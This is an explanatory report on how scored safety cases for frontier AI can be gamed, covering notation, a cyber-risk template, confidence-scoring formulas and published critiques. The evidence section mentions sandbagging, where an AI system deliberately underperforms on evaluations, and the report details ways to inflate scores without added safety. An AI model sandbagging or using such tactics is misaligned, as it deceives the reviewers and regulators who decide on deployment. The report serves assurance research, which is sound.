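# Gaming and Robustness of Structured Safety Cases for AI Systems

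## What a scored safety case is and what counts as gaming one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear engineers began writing them formally in 1965, and the practice later spread to aviation, railways, cars and healthcare. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers security, reliability and other properties. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: an objective the system must meet, an argument that it meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. The author carries the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe. This is the main difference from a test report or a checklist, whose author doesn't have to explain why the results are enough.

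Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models have begun to adopt safety cases. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists several leading developers whose risk policies refer to them, but describes adoption as limited and the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. Even in industries that adopted safety cases earlier, there is little hard evidence that they prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

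A scored safety case receives a number, grade or pass mark that a decision depends on. If that decision is whether to release a system, the developer benefits from a higher score even if the system is no safer.

### One example in two notations

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an argument about one danger, that an AI system might help people carry out cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support this claim. The first is that the system gives no uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

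Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines its parts. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. A solution points to an item of evidence. Contexts, assumptions and justifications hang off the side, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. Cut down and redrawn in GSN, the cyber template looks like this:

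```
G1  Goal: deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk
|     C1  Context: who gets access, and by what means
|
+-- S1  Strategy: argue over the two kinds of cyberattack
    |     A1  Assumption: conventional and novel attacks
    |         together make up all cyberattacks
    |
    +-- G2  Goal: no uplift to attackers using conventional methods
    |   |
    |   +-- G4  Goal: the system scores below the danger
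    |   |       threshold on hacking tasks
    |   |         Sn1  Solution: evaluation results
    |   |
    |   +-- G5  Goal: tasks and threshold are good indicators
    |           of real-world ability
    |             Sn2  Solution: expert input and experiments
    |
    +-- G3  Goal: no risk of novel cyberattacks
              Sn3  Solution: monitoring of system and threats
              Sn4  Solution: policy for revising the safety case
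              Sn5  Solution: protocol for taking the system offline
```

In the G2 branch, the developer tests the AI system against a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might want to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. "Uplift" means that the AI system would let this person perform like someone a tier higher, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer can't test this on real infrastructure, so it uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The developer also needs a threshold score at which the help becomes dangerous, ideally based on experiments with real people at each skill level. It then tests the model with enough prompting, tools and extra training to bring out its full capabilities. It tests the easiest attacks first, on the reasoning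 that a system useless for those is unlikely to be dangerous for harder ones.

The G3 branch contains no capability tests, because nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on the developer to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case if one turns up, and take the system offline if necessary.

The lowest elements of the diagram, here the five solutions and the assumption A1, are its leaves. A reviewer who wants to give the argument a numerical score starts with the leaves.

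Goemans and colleagues drew their own version in the other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), because it is simpler to read. Adelard, the firm that developed CAE, makes the argument optional in its guide *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* where the link between a claim and its support is obvious. In CAE, the top goal, its two subgoals and G4 become claims. The strategy S1 becomes a decomposition block, a type of argument block that splits a claim into parts. The step from real attacks to hacking tasks becomes a substitution block, which replaces a claim that is hard to check with a similar one that is easier. The solutions become evidence, and an evidence incorporation block ties each to its claim.

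Each block also has a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. A1 is the sideclaim of the decomposition (all attacks are either conventional or novel), and G5 is the sideclaim of the substitution (the tasks stand in fairly for the real thing). The sideclaim is the real difference between the two notations. In GSN a strategy is commentary, and SCSC advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy without harming the logic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that in CAE the conclusion follows strictly from the subclaims and the sideclaim together, but not from the subclaims alone.

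Both notations can record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step may fail. Goemans and colleagues attach two to the novel-attack claim: harm could spread faster than monitoring can catch it, and a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product. Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true, and the GSN standard includes an explicit warning about this.

### Who is involved, and what they argue

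The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. Buhl and colleagues allow for reviewers inside or outside the company, and a regulator may both review and decide. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in older safety-critical industries, the organisation that builds the system prepares the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then accepts it if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or major weakness in the evidence.

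Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to AI developers into types that have since become standard. An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. (They add a further type, deference to credible AI advisers, for much more powerful systems.)

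The cyber template is an inability argument, which suits less capable systems best. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control and then on trustworthiness as their systems grow more powerful. The template is still a good example because it is small and was published together with doubts about its own argument.

### Three ways of scoring

To compute a confidence score, the reviewer assigns a probability that each leaf holds, and a formula combines these into a confidence in the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did this for a seven-component fragment of the cyber example and found that 95% confidence in the top claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. The score measures how well the argument supports the claim, not how safe the system is. They compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20, where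 the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who caution that its absolute confidence values mean little and are useful mainly for comparing versions of an argument. In 19 interviews with practitioners that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 people had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view. A regulator who set a pass mark on such a number would be going against Bloomfield and Rushby's advice.

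A rubric grade comes from marking a document against a list of criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 weighted criteria to twelve developers. Both grade safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk, so they only show what a rubric for safety cases might look like. Yu and colleagues come closer by turning established review criteria into explicit rules and having large language models apply them to safety cases written in GSN. A known weakness of adding up marks is that high marks on some criteria can make up for low marks on others. The 2024 paper suggests multiplying the main parts instead, so that a low mark on any of them drags down the total.

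A pass or fail gate turns the case into a yes or a no. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as documents for "go/no go" decisions, and their sketch of one sets the bar at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example. A gate can be applied to a computed score or a rubric. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes several separate gates, so that high accuracy cannot make up for weak human control. Gates tempt developers just below the line most, because a better score gains them a product launch, while a developer already well above the line gains nothing from one.

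### Gaming, error and bias

Gaming a safety case means raising its score without making the system safer or giving anyone a better reason to think it safe. If a developer runs a demanding new test and the model passes honestly, the reviewer's confidence goes up even though the system is no safer than before. This is not gaming, because the higher score reflects better evidence of safety that was already there.

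The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *AI Deployment Authorisation* gives the example of a clinical algorithm that optimised predictions of cost when the goal was better outcomes for patients.

The same document can also result from honest error or confirmation bias. A team may pick hacking tasks that it wrongly believes to be representative, or it may already believe the system is safe and look harder for evidence that agrees, without realizing it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of a published case by outside researchers, treats confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as separate reasons why developers may argue badly for their own systems. AI-written text is a third possible cause. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding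 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when no human involved has understood the system, which can happen without any intention to mislead.

A reviewer mostly cannot tell honest errors, bias and gaming apart from the document alone. Bias and gaming both push the score up, and the honest errors left in a finished document probably do too, because a developer notices and fixes errors that lower its score much faster than errors that raise it. Telling bias from gaming takes material from outside the document, such as earlier drafts, test results that were left out, and a record of who chose the tasks and when.

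The distinction between error, bias and gaming still matters because the remedies differ. Training and better templates help against error. A sceptical outsider helps against bias, since the authors may well accept the correction. Someone gaming the score will look for a way around the correction, so it matters what other ways they have to raise it.

### Four routes

A developer can raise the score through the claim and its scope, the structure of the argument, the evidence, or the reviewer. All four routes are possible in the cyber example.

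The phrase "unacceptable cyber risk" in a safety case's claim has no clear meaning until somebody defines it. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues expanded the novel-attack branch for illustration, they set the threshold at a loss of more than $1 billion within seven days and noted that this version considers only monetary harm. Raising the threshold to $10 billion would make every leaf below it easier to believe, with no change to the system. An attack that shuts down a few hospitals might kill people and still fall below either threshold. SCSC's guidance gives a more obvious example of a restricted claim, an argument that a system "is safe on Tuesdays".

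But narrowing a claim is often honest. SCSC advises authors to limit their claims to what the evidence supports, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a legitimate choice between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. Narrowing becomes gaming when the deployment doesn't narrow too. If a developer argues that its system is safe for vetted customers, releasing it only to them protects the public better, while releasing it to everyone would improve the score without that protection.

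A safety case can also be gamed less visibly through the structure of its argument. In the template, the novel-attack claim rests directly on three items of evidence, with no argument between them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a misuse of the notation. GSN and Adelard's notation both permit it, since GSN allows a goal to rest on a solution and Adelard's argument node is optional. The objection still has force, because Adelard's exception covers links that the intended readers will find obvious, and this link is not obvious. The three items show that the developer would respond to a novel attack, but not that the system is unable to produce one, which a reader would expect an inability argument to show.

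Barrett, Fox and colleagues filled in the missing steps, which exposed the weak points. Their version needs a sideclaim that detection, revision and shutdown follow one another without delay, and another that past attacks, all made without such a system, are a fair guide to how much damage an AI-enabled attack could do in a week. A developer who omits these sideclaims says nothing false, but reviewers then have no place to give them a low score. The split between conventional and novel attacks has a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues correctly call it logically true, since the two are opposites, but any danger the developer fails to list under conventional attacks then falls by definition under novel attacks, the branch with the least argument.

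Most people would probably look for gaming in the evidence first. Goemans and colleagues list among their defeaters that commercial pressure to deploy may give evaluators an incentive to choose tasks at which the system does badly. The threshold can also be set too high if the experiments overstate how well an unaided apprentice performs, which lets the model score higher and still pass. An evaluator who stops early, with plain prompts and no tools, gets the same low score as one who tried everything and found a model that cannot do the task. Goemans and colleagues call this underelicitation, and they ask for documented procedures and independent review of the transcripts to guard against it. They also discuss sandbagging, in which the AI system deliberately underperforms, inflating the safety case's score, possibly without any involvement from the developer.

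A developer can also game a case through the reviewer, leaving the claim, structure and evidence unchanged. The monitoring leaf (Sn3) requires a judgement on whether the monitoring is adequate, and two competent people could reasonably give it 70% and 95%. A developer with a free choice of reviewer can choose the second person. The developer can also make the reviewer's work harder. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents, and SCSC's guidance describes reviewers who spend their time on "industrial archaeology", working out what the argument is, and end up commenting on presentation. Reviewers nearly always know less about the system than the case's authors do, and a polished document benefits from that gap whether or not anyone planned it.

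These routes overlap in practice. A narrower scope makes the evidence easier to gather, and a simpler structure makes it easier to persuade a tired reviewer. Separating the routes is still useful because a rule that closes one may have no effect on another. Displacement here means a shift in gaming from a closed route to an open one.

### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

Regulators outside AI have long chosen between prescriptive and outcome-based rules. A prescriptive rule specifies what someone must build or do, such as how thick a wall lining must be. An outcome-based rule, also called performance-based, specifies the result and leaves the method open, such as requiring the wall to hold back a fire long enough for people to get out. Outcome-based rules allow designs that the rule-writer never imagined, but checking compliance with them takes judgement, whereas an inspector can check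 the thickness of a lining with a ruler.

A free-form safety case, in which the developer chooses its own argument, resembles an outcome-based rule. Buhl and colleagues insist that its objective must be about outcomes ("the system is safe enough") rather than compliance with a design standard or test procedure, and they trace the method to dissatisfaction with rule-following after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. The resemblance is imperfect because an outcome-based rule works best where someone can eventually observe the outcome, and nobody can observe a probability of one in ten million per year for a model that will be obsolete in eighteen months. The reviewer therefore judges the argument, which the developer controls, instead of the outcome.

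A list of permitted argument forms resembles a prescriptive rule because it fixes which kinds of claim, step or template a safety case may contain, and a reviewer can check compliance fairly mechanically. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) could provide the basis for such a list. It sets out three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, provides templates for combining them, and proposes a validator tool that government bodies could use to check submitted cases. The categories are intended as overlapping descriptions, not a closed list, so a regulator would have to turn them into a restriction.

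Specialists disagree about whether to turn safety cases into hard standards. Clymer and colleagues recommend this where appropriate, because hard standards are more objective and make it easier to hold developers to account. Feakins and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose, because safety cases grew out of regulation that sets goals and values flexibility over prescription. They also warn of "paper safety", where writing the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

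The comparison with building rules has one weakness that affects the whole dispute. A developer who follows a prescriptive building rule, such as one requiring a thicker wall lining, changes the building whatever its motives. But a rule about argument forms, such as one requiring a sideclaim for every decomposition, only makes the developer change the document. The AI system stays the same unless writing the sideclaim makes someone check whether it is true.

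## How confidence scores can rise when safety does not

An author can change an argument's confidence score by restructuring the argument, even if the AI system, the tests and the test results stay the same. The size and direction of the change depend on the rule for combining the numbers.

### Two basic rules

Suppose a claim rests on three subclaims, all of which must be true, and a reviewer has 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 confidence in them. The product rule multiplies these numbers, which gives 0.612 as the confidence in the claim. This result is exact if the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the reviewer's confidence in the others.

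The sum of doubts starts from the gaps. The reviewer's doubt about each subclaim is 1 minus the confidence, so the doubts here are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. They add up to 0.45, which leaves a confidence of 0.55. The chance that at least one of several things is wrong never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, so 0.55 is a floor, however the subclaims depend on one another. For n subclaims with confidences c1 to cn:

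```
Product rule:    c1 × c2 × ... × cn
Sum of doubts:   1 − [(1 − c1) + (1 − c2) + ... + (1 − cn)]
                 (or 0, if the doubts add up to more than 1)
```

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe both rules as their earlier method for scoring an Assurance 2.0 case. A sideclaim counts as one more number in the product or the sum.

Barrett and colleagues applied the two rules to part of the novel-attack branch of the cyber example. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each subclaim has its own evidence and its own sideclaim, and the split into three also has a sideclaim,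 so the fragment needs seven confidence scores. They gave the evidence illustrative scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The product rule then gave about 0.2 for the whole fragment. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0.

Barrett and colleagues' requirement of about 99.3% confidence per component for 95% at the top comes from solving each of the two rules for the component confidence. The product rule requires 0.95 to the power of 1/7, or 99.27%. The sum of doubts divides five percentage points of doubt equally among seven components, which gives 99.29%. Barrett and colleagues thought this extremely hard to reach for any claim in the fragment, which is a small part of the full case. A case with seventy components would need about 99.93% in each.

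Every claim the reviewer is less than certain of lowers the total confidence score, so a thorough safety case tends to score lower than a less detailed one. An author who wants a higher score has a reason to write less.

### Three ways to move the number

The confidence values in these examples are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the rules.

If a safety case has seven leaves, each with a confidence of 0.98, the product rule gives a score of 0.868. If the author merges them into three leaves and the reviewer again gives each one 0.98, the score rises to 0.941. The cyber template and the expanded version by Barrett and colleagues differ in much the same way, since the expanded version writes out four sideclaims and so has seven components instead of three.

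Merging leaves does not raise the score if the reviewer is careful. A merged leaf that replaces two of the old ones should get 0.960, and one that replaces three should get 0.941, so the product is still 0.868. The score rises only if the reviewer gives a broad statement the same number as a narrow one, a mistake that is more likely when the broad statement no longer lists what could go wrong.

An average has the opposite weakness. Suppose the reviewer has 0.2 confidence that the model is harmless at one type of hacking task and 0.95 confidence for another type. The plain average is 0.575. If the author adds eight more types of task, all at 0.95, the average rises to 0.875, and the model is as dangerous at the first type as it was before. With fourteen strong leaves beside the weak one, the average reaches 0.9. (Under the product rule the same padding would backfire, cutting the score from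 0.19 to 0.13.)

The third manipulation is to present two pieces of support for the same claim as independent when they are not. A developer runs two sets of hacking tasks, and each set alone would give the reviewer 0.9 confidence that the system offers attackers no uplift. If the two sets fail independently, both are misleading only one time in a hundred, and the combined confidence is 0.99. But if the testers used the same weak prompts for both, whatever hid the model's ability in one set also hid it in the other, so the second set adds nothing and the confidence stays at 0.9. If half of the doubt about each set comes from a shared cause, the combined confidence is 0.947, which leaves about five times as much doubt as the independence assumption implies.

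### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas since the 1990s. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examines twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five build Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. Six draw on theories of evidence that separate disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. One takes weighted averages of ratings.

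Graydon and Holloway asked whether each technique's output was good enough for deciding to put a critical system into service. Most proposers had offered one worked example with a plausible result, and only two techniques came with data. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski had 31 master's students judge small arguments. The students' answers differed from the formula's by 0.66 to 1.10 categories on a rating scale, and from their own earlier answers by almost as much. The experimenters also used the students' answers to calibrate the formula, which weakens the test. The other data came from a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts, after watching a presentation about a technique, agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

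Graydon and Holloway then tried to break each technique. They first reproduced the published example, then changed the argument while keeping the original weights and combination rules, so that no one could blame the results on unfair settings. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three, because two papers had no worked example they could reproduce and the example in the third was not suited to variation. With six techniques, strong evidence for one claim could mask missing or contrary evidence for another. Three techniques gave different scores depending on how the analyst divided up the hazards, and three had faults unique to them.

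Their fullest example of masking uses a technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, which rates how far each item of evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. The system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a mathematical proof shows that the hazard can't arise, and the analyst rates the proof 0.8 sufficient. The evidence for the last hazard is a fault analysis and a set of test results, which combine to 0.815. The technique averages the 21 branches with equal weights, which gives the safety claim a score of 0.801.

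Graydon and Holloway then supposed that somebody had typed the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, so the proof shows nothing about it. Its rating drops from 0.8 to 0.05, but the score for the whole system drops only from 0.801 to 0.765. In another version, the operating record shows that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows, and the system still scores 0.777. The technique's developers had rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. The uncertainty is about 0.1 in all of these versions, so the arguments pass that test.

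They also merged the first nineteen hazards into one, with the system and the evidence unchanged, and reported that the score fell to 0.079. That figure is wrong because they divided by 21, but the merged argument has three branches. The technique's formula gives 0.555, so their conclusion that the technique would now reject the argument doesn't follow. Their wider point still holds, because regrouping the same hazards moves the score between 0.765 and 0.555. An author who started with the merged version could raise the score by splitting one hazard into nineteen.

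The other example concerns completeness. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues used a belief network to calculate confidence in the claim that a system is safe because two hazards, A and B, have been eliminated. The argument holds only if A and B are the only hazards that matter. With 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete, the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway found that raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90.0%, while cutting it to 0.1%, which means the list is almost certainly incomplete, still gave 86.4%.

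One technique relies on a questionnaire about the hazard log, the document that records what could go wrong. The questions are whether different people wrote and checked the log, whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers, known to be incompetent, who work separately and attended the workshops. Their long record of failure counts as information on their competence, so every answer is yes and the technique assigns the log very high confidence.

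Cyra and Górski's formula, which multiplies much like the product rule, errs in the other direction. Graydon and Holloway gave it twenty hazards, with certainty that the developer had dealt with four of them, very high confidence for thirteen and high confidence for three. The formula gave very low confidence in the system, as it also does when the evidence for nineteen hazards is perfect and one hazard has almost no evidence. A pass mark strict enough to fail the second system would also fail the first, so the developer of a decent system has a motive to cut parts of its argument.

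None of these examples involves a dishonest author, and Graydon and Holloway were testing whether the techniques work at all. But an author can use the same results to game a score, because a score that hardly changes when a proof fails also hardly changes when the author leaves the proof out.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such results are implausible and blame the order in which arguments are assessed. Most of the twelve techniques use one calculation to decide both whether the argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, which allows only six kinds of argument block, a reviewer first checks that each claim follows from those beneath it and that the evidence justifies the lowest-level claims. Reviewers also search for defeaters, and the author must answer each one or record it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. An argument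 gets a confidence score only after it passes both stages.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also abandoned their own two general rules for scoring confidence. Under either rule, confidence falls with each level of the argument, so the top claim always scores very low. The score also barely depends on the argument's structure. Adding a second, independent line of evidence for a claim gives the reader more reason to believe it, yet both rules lower the score. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this to a confusion between logic and probability. Logic requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its purpose, while a measure of confidence must account for why the author included each one.

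The new method starts from concerns, which are the possible situations in which the parent claim is false. Each concern has its own probability. A subclaim eliminates some of the concerns, and confidence is the share that the subclaims eliminate together. This share depends on how the subclaims relate to each other, and there are four main cases.

Diverse subclaims address the same concerns by different means. For example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, in which a tool inspects the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

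Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the concerns, such as one hazard or one operating condition. Overall confidence is then the average of the confidence in each part, weighted by that part's share of the risk. If 60% of the risk lies with hazard 1 alone, 30% with hazard 2 alone and 10% elsewhere, and the reviewer has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the three parts, overall confidence is 90.5%.

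A contained subclaim eliminates only concerns that another subclaim already eliminates, so the argument's score is that of its strongest subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for such arguments in themselves, but they keep the formula as a cautious limit for authors who can't show that their subclaims are independent.

Cumulative subclaims build on each other in sequence, and the reviewer multiplies together the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The fragment from Barrett and colleagues is an example, since nobody can revise a safety case in response to an attack that monitoring missed. Once each item's sideclaim is included, the three steps have 48%, 81% and 56% confidence, so the old product rule correctly gives 21.8%.

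In every case the reviewer then multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim, which says that the subclaims really do relate in the way the author has stated. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on one set of numbers, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relation between the three subclaims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts (old rule) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product (old rule) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
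| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 |
| Contained | largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

(In the cumulative row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the reviewer's confidence in the later steps given that the earlier ones succeeded.)

They use this method to answer Graydon and Holloway's examples one by one. To the masking example, they reply that no reviewer would have accepted the claim about the hazard with the failed proof, so the case would have gone back to its author before anyone calculated a score. To the hazard-list example, they reply that the list is a sideclaim, so confidence in the list is multiplied by confidence in the rest of the argument. If confidence in the two hazards is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives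 a score of 76.5%, and 99.9% gives 89.9%. Confidence of 0.1% in the list would give 0.09%, although the logical check would already have stopped the case. They concede the complaint about formulas that multiply, and cite it as a reason to drop the product rule except in cumulative arguments.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how regrouping hazards can raise average confidence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived. They argue that a real partition follows natural divisions, and that a reviewer who splits one test campaign into ten parts will have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

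The reply on hazard lists is convincing, because multiplying by the sideclaim fixes the fault directly. The reply on masking is only as good as the logical check, which limits how weak a hidden leaf can be but does not prevent the hiding. A leaf at 0.05 would fail any honest review, but a leaf at 0.6 might pass, since a reviewer at that stage can only accept or reject a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the logical check cannot express that some claims are less certain than others, and they expect the less certain claims to show up in the numbers. They do show up in the scores of individual leaves. But one leaf at 0.6 among nine at 0.95 gives an equal-weight average of 0.915, so a board that reads only the top figure will not see the weak leaf.

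The reply on regrouping assumes that reviewers adjust their numbers when an author cuts a claim into smaller pieces, as they would also have to do when an author merges leaves. Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and worked examples but report no trial with reviewers. Graydon and Holloway had asked for such trials to test whether different people give one argument similar scores, whether different acceptable arguments for one system score alike, and whether high scores go with fewer accidents.

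### Analysis: choosing the type that scores best

Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the assessor uses the formula that fits the argument. They don't consider an author who chooses the argument type for its score, so the reasoning here is an inference from their formulas, not one of their findings.

With a pass mark of 0.85, the same three subclaims in the table above fail as a cumulative argument but pass as a partitioned, contained or diverse one, so an author may be tempted to use a false label. A reviewer can easily catch some false labels by asking whether each subclaim alone would give any reason to believe the parent claim. Detecting an attack within a day gives no reason to think that the system will go offline, so an author could hardly present that chain as diverse.

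Telling diverse supports from contained ones is much harder, because the diagram looks the same in both cases. The difference is whether the supports share a cause of failure, which depends on the testing rather than the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that assessors may not know whether subcases are correlated, and suggest trying the alternatives to see how much the correlation matters.

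The safeguard is the sideclaim that the supports are independent. In the example with testing and static analysis, 90% confidence in the sideclaim lowers the combined score from 99.5% to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone, so a sceptical reviewer can remove the gain. With two supports at 0.9, labelling them diverse gives a higher score than labelling them contained only when the reviewer is more than 91% sure that they are independent. The outcome then depends on the reviewer's confidence in that one claim, and there may be little evidence for it when a single company has run both sets of tests with the same staff and methods.

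An author can also raise the score of a partitioned argument by choosing its weights. If the two types of hacking task score 0.2 and 0.95, equal weights give 0.575. If the author argues that the first type carries only a tenth of the risk, the score rises to 0.875, the same as with eight padding leaves. Weights prevent padding only if someone other than the author sets them, or if the author has to justify them with evidence about risk.

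Averaging can also change what the score measures. If a system is safe only when it copes with every hazard, the probability that it is safe can't exceed the probability that it copes with the worst hazard, which is 0.2 in this example. The average, 0.575, is the probability that the system copes with one of the two hazards picked at random. Both probabilities are useful, but a reader who sees "confidence that the system is safe: 0.575" will probably take it for the probability that the system copes with both hazards.

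An example in Bloomfield and Rushby's report has a similar ambiguity. The claim that some software is correct rests on a correct specification (99%), passed tests (97%) and a correct test oracle, the standard for judging whether a test output is right (92%). They average these to 96%. If all three must hold and are independent, the combined confidence is their product, 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the average ignores dependencies between the subclaims, and they then build a belief network for the same example. With the network's invented inputs, a third of incorrect systems would pass the tests, a weakness the 96% average does not reflect. They recommend such networks where dependencies are complex, but a person has to build each one and make more choices in doing so.

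The method also gives the author and the assessor some discretion outside the type. Either may apply an extra factor to a step if they think it desirable. Assessors may also leave a residual doubt out of the calculation once they class it as negligible, so reclassifying a doubt as negligible can raise the score.

These choices matter because the score can be used to estimate risk. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate overall risk as the confidence in the argument times the risk if the argument is right, plus the doubt times the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is one in ten million if the argument is right and one in a thousand if it is wrong. With 0.9 confidence, the overall risk is about one in ten thousand. If relabeling two overlapping tests as independent raises the confidence to 0.99, the estimated risk falls tenfold, to about one in a hundred thousand, although the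 system is no safer.

A regulator could require the contained formula unless the author demonstrates independence. That would remove the reward for falsely labeling evidence as independent, but it would also remove the reward for a second line of evidence that is independent but hard to prove so, and developers might stop producing such evidence. Reporting a range, such as 0.9 to 0.99, would show the uncertainty, though anyone applying a single pass mark would still have to use one end of the range.

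The choice of type also arises outside Assurance 2.0. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) show how to turn a whole GSN diagram into a calculation. Each element gets three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Each link gets its own rating of how far the conclusion would follow if the premise were true and how far if it were false. This makes weak links visible. In their example, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86 even with perfect evidence at every leaf that has evidence, because each link carries some uncertainty.

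Before calculating anything, the analyst has to decide how each group of subclaims supports its parent: all must hold (conjunction), any one is enough (disjunction), or several sources bear on a single claim (fusion). The diagram may show the strategy explicitly, or the analyst may have to infer it. One subgoal in the example has no evidence under it. Because the analyst reads that step as a fusion of independent sources, the empty subgoal does not affect the score. If the analyst had read the step as a conjunction, the missing evidence would have lowered the score.

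Herd and colleagues recognise that their rules for combining evidence assume the pieces of evidence are independent, and that real arguments often violate this assumption, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model. They leave a proper treatment of shared sources to future work. This is a large gap for AI safety cases, where much of the evidence may come from one team's evaluations of one model.

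### What practitioners make of the numbers

Few engineers who write safety cases use these formulas. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, from industries including cars, aviation and defence. All 19 relied on review by other people, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Thirteen knew of quantitative methods but had never applied one to a real system, and two had. The interviewers recruited from their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

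Most participants disliked using numbers, for several reasons. Some doubted that the methods give trustworthy results, and feared that managers would believe a figure because engineers usually trust figures. Others didn't know how to choose the inputs. One pointed out that two assessors might enter totally different numbers, and asked "who do we trust?" Ten had trouble interpreting the output. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this with a score that rises from 0.82 to 0.87 after more work, though nobody can say whether either figure is high enough to deploy the system. The methods also take considerable effort. One recent method requires four numbers for every leaf and three more for every parent claim, and an industrial case may have around 500 elements. Barrett and colleagues tried having language models estimate the leaf values, which would save labour but would not settle how to combine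 them.

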